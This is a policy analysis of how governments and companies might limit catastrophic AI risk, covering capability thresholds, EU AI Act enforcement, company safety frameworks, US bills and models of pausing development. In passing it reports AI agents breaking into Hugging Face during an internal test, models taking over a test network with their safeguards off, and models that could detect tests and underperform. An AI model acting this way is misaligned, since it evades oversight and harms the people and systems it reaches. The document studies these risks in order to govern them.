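Schwab and colleagues define loss of control as covering systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down, and systems that resist oversight or repeatedly improve themselves. A use prohibition is poorly suited to this risk, because hardly anyone would choose to lose control of a system. Existing rules approach it in very different ways. Under Emirati principles, AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. An assessment framework in New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication, and Indian guidelines require human approval of critical actions.

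The table compares loss of control with three other harms. "Holds" means a use prohibition still prevents most of the harm despite the problem in that row, "weakens" means it prevents some, and "fails" means it prevents little. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Problem | Social scoring | Intimate images | Cyber intrusion | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks combine | Holds: the agency answers for the final rating | Holds: a filter can check the final image | Weakens: many steps resemble routine computer work | Fails: the agent combines the steps itself |
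| One skill has good and bad uses | Holds: the agency knows its data and its purpose | Holds: few people need the prohibited images | Weakens: defenders need the same skill, so providers must vet them | Weakens: useful agents also need independence and persistence |
| Agents choose their own steps | Weakens: an agent may use unrelated data without being told to | Holds: the filter still checks the result | Fails: the Medicare agent was looking up statistics | Fails: nobody chose the forbidden act |
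| Harm comes before release | Holds: a system in a laboratory penalises nobody | Holds: most harm comes from products in use | Fails: Hugging Face was the victim of an internal test | Fails: the danger can begin in training |
| Models spread beyond a provider's reach | Holds: agencies and companies are easy to identify | Weakens: private users are hard to find | Weakens: attackers may be anonymous or abroad | Fails: nobody can switch off every copy |
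| Lawful uses add up | Weakens: many separate lawful ratings can exclude the same person | Holds: each image is illegal by itself | Weakens: shared software lets one flaw expose many users | Fails: society can come to depend on agents gradually |

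## Setting capability thresholds and deciding what follows when one is crossed

A capability threshold applies to a model regardless of how it is used, so it can take effect before a criminal picks a target or an agent takes a forbidden step. This gives it an advantage over use prohibitions in guarding against cyber intrusion and loss of control. But it depends on measuring what a model can do, and any error in that measurement carries over into the restriction.

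### The parts of a threshold

Anyone who sets a threshold has six choices to make. The table shows them for an invented threshold on cyber intrusion.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | An attack that shuts down hospitals or power supplies |
| Measure | How often the model breaks into a well-defended practice network without human help |
| Level | Success in half of the attempts |
| Safety margin | Act at one attempt in ten, because tests can understate ability |
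| Assessor | A government institute that tests the model before release |
| Consequence | Only vetted defenders may use the skill, and the developer must protect the model from theft |

A capability test should resemble the harm it is meant to predict. A quiz about computer security is cheap to run, but a model can do well on it without being able to break into a computer system. The consequence of crossing a threshold needs to be settled in advance, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong motive to play down a bad result.

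*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as an if-then rule. If a measure of danger reaches a stated level, a measure of the safeguards has to reach a matching level. If the safeguards can't reach it, the company pauses development or release until they can. A voluntary American standard from 2023, quoted in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), similarly advises that development and deployment should stop safely when catastrophic risks are present, until developers can manage them.

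### Computing power, test results or estimated risk

The amount of computation used in training is the simplest trigger. A developer knows it before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the developer's records. But it is only a proxy for danger, and the relationship between the two changes. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model as capable as one that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the EU's threshold.

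The same threshold also covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. The experts who led drafting of the EU's code of practice for advanced models assumed only 5 to 15 providers would face the extra duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 within a few years.

Whether a government should raise or lower a training compute threshold depends on which danger it wants to address. Singling out the most advanced models requires raising the threshold as training runs grow. The same threshold can't also catch every model that can help build a biological weapon, because that requires lowering it as training becomes more efficient. The drafters want to concentrate on the most advanced models, which is how they read the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. A model below the threshold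 could then be as dangerous in 2029 as today's most dangerous models without facing the extra duties, and this would be safe only if society had better defences by then.

Test results reflect the danger more closely, but they arrive after training and depend on the tester's skill. Estimated risk reflects it most closely, because it combines ability with the number of people who might misuse it and the strength of the defences, but it is also the hardest to measure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung described this trade-off early on in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They recommend that companies decide how much risk is too much, use that figure to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

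Suppose, for illustration, that a government will let AI add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. If 100 groups a year attempt one, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding without AI, the yearly risk without AI is 1 in 10,000. AI could then double each group's chance of success before the added risk reached the limit. If 1,000 groups attempt an attack, AI could raise each group's chance by only 10% before reaching the same limit.

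Neither threshold would be easy to test. The results of the 2025 laboratory trial were consistent with anything from a fall in novices' success rate to more than a doubling of it. Even if success at those tasks perfectly predicted success in an attack, the trial could not have shown whether the models had crossed either threshold.

### What happens when a test is wrong

Suppose models become dangerous at a true ability of 60 points, and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The table compares three rules applied to a dangerous model with a true ability of 62 and a harmless one at 55. The last column assumes the test also understates ability by 10 points every time.

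| Rule | Dangerous model missed | Harmless model restricted | Dangerous model missed if the test reads 10 points low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict at 60 | 34% | 16% | 95% |
| Restrict at 52 | 2% | 73% | 50% |
| Average four tests and restrict at 57 | 2% | 21% | 98% |

A safety margin of 8 points makes it much less likely that the dangerous model escapes restriction, but it usually restricts the harmless one too. If test errors are random, averaging four tests reduces this problem, because the errors partly cancel out and a margin of 3 points is enough. But if every test understates ability, this rule does worst of all, because averaging leaves the shared error in place and makes the regulator more confident in the wrong answer.

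Tests can understate a model's ability because the testers spend too little on computing or because the model detects the test and underperforms. They can also overstate it, for example if the answers were in the model's training data. If a test overstated ability by 10 points, the first rule would restrict the harmless model 84% of the time.

The margin should depend on what each mistake costs. If restricting a harmless model costs €1 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs €50 billion on average, the regulator should restrict any model with more than a 1-in-51 (about 2%) chance of being dangerous. A regulator who needs to be more than 50% sure before acting implicitly treats the two mistakes as equally costly.

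### Why limits from aviation and nuclear power transfer poorly

Aviation regulators accept a technical failure that could destroy an airliner only if they expect it less than once in a billion flight hours. They derived this figure from past experience, when serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the risk equally between them.

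The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year of core damage, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large early release of radiation. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, one would suffer it about every 25 years.

For AI catastrophes, there is no accident rate to start from and no complete list of failures to divide the risk between. It is also unclear what unit should replace the flight hour. If 700 million people each used a chatbot for an hour a week, they would use it for about 36 billion hours a year. A risk of one catastrophe per billion hours, which is strict for an airliner, would mean about 36 catastrophes a year. Unlike mechanical wear, attackers also look for whatever the safeguards miss.

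The nuclear industry needed decades to make its risk estimates useful. Jackson and colleagues trace its approach to a 1975 study of American reactors. The EU's code of practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling for AI, but they find no agreement on what counts as state of the art. The figures from aviation and nuclear power are still useful for comparison. A company that accepts a 1% chance of a catastrophe should be able to explain why it accepts a risk 100 times the yearly benchmark for damage to a reactor core.

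### The EU's rules, step by step

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which triggers extra duties. *Article 51* also allows the European Commission to designate a model trained with less computation if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The Commission must update the 10^25 figure when technical progress makes this necessary. It can do so without a new act of Parliament and the Council, which would be needed to change the list of prohibited practices.

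A provider has to notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they often know before training ends (Recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not create systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Computation is therefore a first filter, and evidence about capability can change the result in either direction.

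If the classification stands, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers who sign the voluntary code of practice have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those who show compliance in other ways.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable:

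1. It defines measurable levels of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached.
2. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It adds a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that might fail.
4. It proceeds with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable.

If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider has to reduce and reassess them before it proceeds. It may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It must also give the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Describing these conditions is particularly useful because it gives the regulator a list of events that should prompt a new review.

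The code covers development as well as release, so it applies more broadly than Article 5. Its main weakness is that each company decides what "acceptable" means. Two companies could find the same risk and reach opposite decisions while both following the code, as long as they justified their criteria. Risk estimates can also be words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

Another provision exempts a provider from the code's security rules for any model less capable than one anyone can already download. The rationale is that stealing such a model would cause little marginal harm, since the thief could get a better one for free. But each powerful open release then exempts more closed models from those rules.

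### What the Commission can do to a provider

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider meet its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request measures against a risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

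The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine can apply to a provider that breaks the rules, ignores a measure under Article 93, gives misleading information or refuses access to a model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the maximum for prohibited practices as 7% or €35 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million for neglecting a catastrophic risk, and up to €1.4 billion for using AI to infer its employees' emotions. Losing the European market would probably cost a large developer more than either fine, so the power to withdraw a model may matter more than the size of the fine.

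Evaluating a frontier model also requires expert staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people at the office work on AI safety, while the drafters of the code had called for 100. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office also gets outside help from a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026).

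### The first requests and the warning about recalls

The AI Office first used its new powers on Monday 24 August 2026, when it sent companies formal requests for information. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq (2026) gives 29 August, but this cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions a post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, published on the weekend of 29 August, which may be the source of the later date.

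*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the European Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some had to explain how they comply with copyright law. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. It did not name the recipients, so it is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

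On 11 September, after further reports about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for providers to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was describing a legal power and did not announce a decision to use it. On 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so European officials did not have to rely entirely on the companies' own results.

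Withdrawing a hosted model would end European customers' access to it, but the model would remain in the provider's laboratory in California, and an agent running there could still break into a European server.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Developers set most existing capability thresholds. Sixteen companies made safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and twelve later published frameworks for handling catastrophic risks. Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers and listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

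Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting practices that already exist.

All twelve companies scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, and wrote that they "may consider" a pause instead of committing to one. Seven scored zero for internal audits. Safeguards against loss of control were especially undeveloped, and most companies described research they hoped to do.

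These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careless company could score well and a careful one with a vague framework would score badly. The researchers also work for SaferAI, a group that helped develop the standard they applied. Still, outsiders can only hold companies to what they promised, and the study is strong evidence that most of the promises were too vague to enforce.

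### Moving the line as models approach it

Because companies write their own thresholds, they can change them. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next risk level, which no longer required protection against theft by certain insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead, and it promised regular public risk reports instead.

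OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April 2025. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Revisions can strengthen a framework too, as when Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

Some changes to thresholds are sensible, since a threshold written before anyone has built a dangerous model will contain mistakes. But outsiders can't always tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or weakening its commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. The EU's code addresses this by requiring signatories to record how and why they changed their framework. A regulator could go further and delay any weakening of a threshold by, say, six months. A company could still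 correct a mistake, but it could not loosen a threshold the week before a release.

### GPT-6 Astra crosses the "Critical" threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of concern. A model rated "High" could make existing kinds of severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could create entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during its development.

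In cybersecurity, a model reaches "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at this level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a "Critical" standard.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" but still released it, limiting its most dangerous abilities to vetted users. By mid-November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so any halt was short. The 2025 text would have allowed this if OpenAI had first specified the necessary safeguards and controls. The rule therefore works more like a condition than a red line, and OpenAI itself decides when it has met that condition.

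In December, the UK AI Security Institute supported the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Its testers gave both models a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With the models' safeguards off, both took over the network without human help in every completed run and did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

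The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was actively defending the network and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. These differences could matter a great deal in an attack on a bank with a security team on duty at night, but they matter less for a small hospital without one. At $168 per attempt, an attacker could afford to try thousands of targets.

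The result also shows why a safety margin based on test scores can fail. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded on this network. A regulator who planned to act when success reached 10% would have had no warning, because the rate went from zero to 100% between one tested model and the next. Testers could get earlier warning by measuring how far a model gets through an attack, not just whether it finishes.

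Limiting access keeps the skill away from most criminals, but it doesn't prevent harm before release, such as the harm OpenAI's own agents caused from inside the company. The requirement for safeguards during development therefore matters, but outsiders have the least evidence about whether a company has met it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. The evaluation group METR had an unusual opportunity to check this claim, and its best guess in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was that Anthropic was right.

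METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would stop them. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

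This verdict is reassuring for July 2026 but worrying for the following year. An argument that a model can't do serious harm weakens as models become more capable. Once it no longer holds, the developer has to show either that the model wouldn't try to do harm or that safeguards would stop it if it did. METR's review suggests that Anthropic, which had the highest-scoring framework, was not ready to show either convincingly.

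The review also shows the value of an assessor who can see more than the public. People who read only the published report would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than METR did. But METR had access because Anthropic granted it, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

### American law and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, including when they use models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

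Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, that fine would be 0.005% of revenue, or one six-hundredth of the EU's maximum. The law may even encourage vagueness, because a company can avoid violating its framework by saying only that it "may consider" a pause, rather than promising to pause at a precise level.

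At the federal level, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may have to start before they know what to check.

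Members of Congress have made three stronger proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws, and none had passed by early December.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Can the government block a model? |
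|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for unintended acts that harm others | Yes |

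Requiring approval and allowing a block have different effects when a regulator is short of staff. Suppose developers finish 30 advanced models in a year and the regulator can examine only 10. If each model needs approval, the other 20 have to wait, whether they are useful or dangerous. If the regulator can only block models it has examined, those 20 reach the public without an examination. Developers and their customers bear the burden of a slow regulator under the MONITOR Act, while potential victims would bear more of it under the FRONTIER Act.

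Approval before release would also not cover a model that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The SAFE AI Act is better suited to that danger because it would put evaluators inside the company. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the average pace since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by 21 points in that time, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

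### Objections to capability thresholds

Thresholds go out of date, and a law that contains a precise number may be hard to correct. The best remedy is for the legislature to define the harm and the consequence, and for an agency to set the number and the test. The AI Act partly works this way, since the Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations itself. But an agency under pressure from industry can raise the number quietly. Requiring it to publish its reasons would make that harder without slowing down necessary corrections.

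Tests also fall behind the models. In April 2026 a model first beat the UK institute's small, weakly defended practice network, and by December two models could beat its hardest network every time. A test that every new model passes can't measure how much the next one has improved. Regulators therefore need to build harder tests before the existing ones become too easy, which means spending money while those still seem adequate.

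The most immediate objection is that a rule about a model affects everyone who uses it. A teacher who plans lessons with GPT-6 Astra has no interest in breaking into networks, but would lose the model if a government withdrew it because of that skill. Lawmakers can reduce this harm by restricting the dangerous skill instead of the model, as OpenAI did, but this works less well when the skill is hard to separate from useful ones.

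Testing and reporting also cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. If they cost €5 million per model, that is 0.05% of a €10 billion budget but 5% of a €100 million budget. Samwald and colleagues allow simpler compliance for smaller companies. It is reasonable to reduce these companies' paperwork somewhat, but not their testing, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large company's.

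Thresholds are most useful when a test can measure a dangerous skill and a safeguard can contain it. Cyber intrusion comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, since testers can watch a model attack a practice network and a provider can vet its customers. Loss of control is much harder because a model with the goal of avoiding restrictions would have a reason to perform poorly on the test, and developers do not yet have safeguards that they can show would contain it. If a model crosses this threshold, the only reliable response is to stop developing more capable models, but a company that stops alone may be overtaken.

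## Slowing development and agreeing limits between states

Most restrictions apply to a finished model or to the people who use it. A government has reason to limit development when harm can start inside a laboratory, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or when nobody can show that safeguards would contain the next model. Such a limit delays the benefits of more capable AI as well as its dangers, so it is hard to justify as a way to prevent fraud or deepfakes but easier as a way to prevent loss of control.

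### The case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it helps build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face intrusion. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

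Extra time helps only if researchers can use it. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for serious deception or cyberattacks and offered little to study. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it, and Amodei believes one or two more years of research could greatly reduce the danger.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier company, joint limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. It calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Companies would keep training models throughout, but the paper asks for laws that include speed limits on self-improvement. The SAFE AI Act would let the American government require something similar.

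Many AI company employees also want the option of slowing down. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

### Four rules for pacing a company

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four rules. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. A government could impose it with little preparation. But staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data before the pause begins.

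Under the second rule, companies would reserve minimum shares of their computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because most projects involve both, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers may avoid testing the company's real production code, since publication would reveal its secrets. The forecasters would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules work.

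The third rule would limit companies to older models for AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before the company used it to help build the next one. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to the next model.

The fourth is a ceiling on risk, such as the 1% per company per month discussed earlier. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk. The AI Futures Project considers this the best rule if a government can carry it out well. It rewards anything that makes development safer, even methods that are ten times less efficient, and it slows companies most in the late stages, when the danger is greatest. But risk estimates are subjective, so companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a government could use the estimates to punish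 a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing power leave less room for such pressure and abuse.

The group is confident that strong limits should begin by roughly the time AI can fully automate software engineering. In August its members disagreed about whether starting immediately would do much good, but all supported a moderate trial straight away.

### Banning superintelligence until conditions are met

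In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a stricter proposal, a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

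This precautionary rule leaves existing models and specialised tools alone. The main practical difficulty is deciding where to stop, because developers would approach superintelligence gradually and no agreed test shows how close they are. A regulator would therefore have to halt development somewhere below it. The condition of scientific consensus is also vague. If a tenth of experts still objected, governments might disagree about whether to lift the ban. Nobody could study a superintelligent system directly, so evidence of its safety would have to come from weaker models, which might behave differently.

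### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, as Bostrom assumes in calculating the best delay. Growiec and Prettner's low limits on acceptable risk would still justify waiting for years. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments can reduce risk without slowing progress much by avoiding heavy regulation for now and building the ability to regulate competently later. This works if governments recognise the danger early enough to use that ability.

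Other critics object to the people who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies and protect large ones. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits, which makes suspicion of a cartel understandable.

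A limit that applied only to the frontier could let smaller companies catch up while the leaders waited. The objection that a slowdown would act as a cartel is stronger against agreements between companies than against a law. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, rather than any one laboratory, should determine the pace of AI. But a government that controls the pace also gains power over the industry, and it may keep the most capable models for itself.

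### Danger from running a model and from building the next one

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies whether a government can promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay. Gan models two kinds of hazard. An AI system in use can act against its developers' intentions at any time, so the hazard of running it builds up month by month. The hazard of advancing comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much capability increases, regardless of how long that takes.

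Suppose, for illustration, that each month a company runs a model adds 0.005 to the cumulative hazard, and each step to a stronger model adds 0.03. Ten steps in ten months add up to 0.35. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), so the chance of catastrophe is about 30%. If the company takes three months over each step, the hazard rises to 0.45 and the chance to 36%, because models run for longer and each step is as dangerous as before. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. If safety research halves both hazards throughout the slower schedule, the chance falls to 20%.

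### Learning first and developing later

Gan applies the model to the period between full automation of software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. The remaining 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. The government wants to keep the combined hazard of three companies below 4.9% a month. It can delay development by at most a year, because a rival would catch up after that.

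Without safety research, running the final model would create a hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety research, so the total is about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months available (the original 18 plus a year of delay). But if research is half as productive as Gan assumes, it takes 34 months, and no rule can satisfy both promises.

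Gan's solution is for the company to put all its computing power into safety research for a year, then turn to development. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research. The company keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed.

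At that minimum productivity, the plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, so their loss over two years is 100%. The five-year loss is much smaller because most of the value comes later, when models are better and computing power is more plentiful.

Better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss from the plan. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. The company could then keep serving customers during development, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1%, with the risk still about 8%.

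All these inputs are judgements. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay come from the AI Futures Project. Gan estimates how productive safety research is from the group's guess that good regulation would cut the risk to 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Other forecasters are more optimistic, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5% to 10%.

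If the full-speed risk were 25% and the ceiling stayed the same, research would have to halve the final hazard only about 3.6 times, which would take less than 11 months. The plan is much harder if lessons from early models do not apply to later ones. If half of the safety knowledge is lost as capability rises, a year of learning is not enough, even at the productivity Gan assumes.

Like the monthly limits discussed earlier, the ceiling alone allows a large total risk. A hazard of 4.9% a month for all 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan's plan carries much less total risk because the hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

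### Why a late pause can do harm

In Gan's scenario, a pause with the usual amount of safety research lowers the total risk if it starts before about month 16 and raises it after that. If the company spends the pause serving customers, the cutoff comes about a month earlier. Late pauses raise the risk even though three quarters of the danger from developing at full speed comes in the last three months. A pause stops only the danger from further development, while the current model keeps running, and by that stage the model is very dangerous. There is also little development left that new safety knowledge could make safer.

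A late pause also cannot undo risk already taken, and at full speed the companies exceed the ceiling from month 13. A 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 15% if the computing power for capability research goes to safety research instead. Waiting is better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early lessons fade. In one such case, the best time to start is month nine, but waiting until then only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

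Gan's pauses leave the newest model in use. A government could also order companies to switch it off, which would remove much of the danger of a late pause. But customers would lose more, and the government would have to give the order while people could still carry it out.

Slowing development can increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, fixed shares of computing power raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, because companies spend longer running dangerous models. Letting companies use only older models for AI research raises it by about 17 points, because most of the delay comes near the end.

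### When a rival keeps going

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds these estimates into a model of a leading country and a follower that races at full speed. The table shows the model's results when only the leader restrains itself.

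| Leader's policy | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both countries develop to the end |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

The risk ceiling does worst in the middle column, although it reduces the risk from the leader's own development from 75% to 65% when Gan leaves the follower out. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, so the follower, which does less safety research, catches up when both countries' models are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project favoured a ceiling partly because it would slow development late, but Gan's result suggests that this helps only if the rival slows down too.

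The middle column also optimistically assumes that the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other's AI. Gan drops this assumption in the right-hand column, where none of the policies in the table reduces the risk below 86%. A country can do some good alone, for example by protecting its models from theft. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. But large reductions in risk require either an agreement or a winner that can end the danger.

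### How long a mutual pause can last

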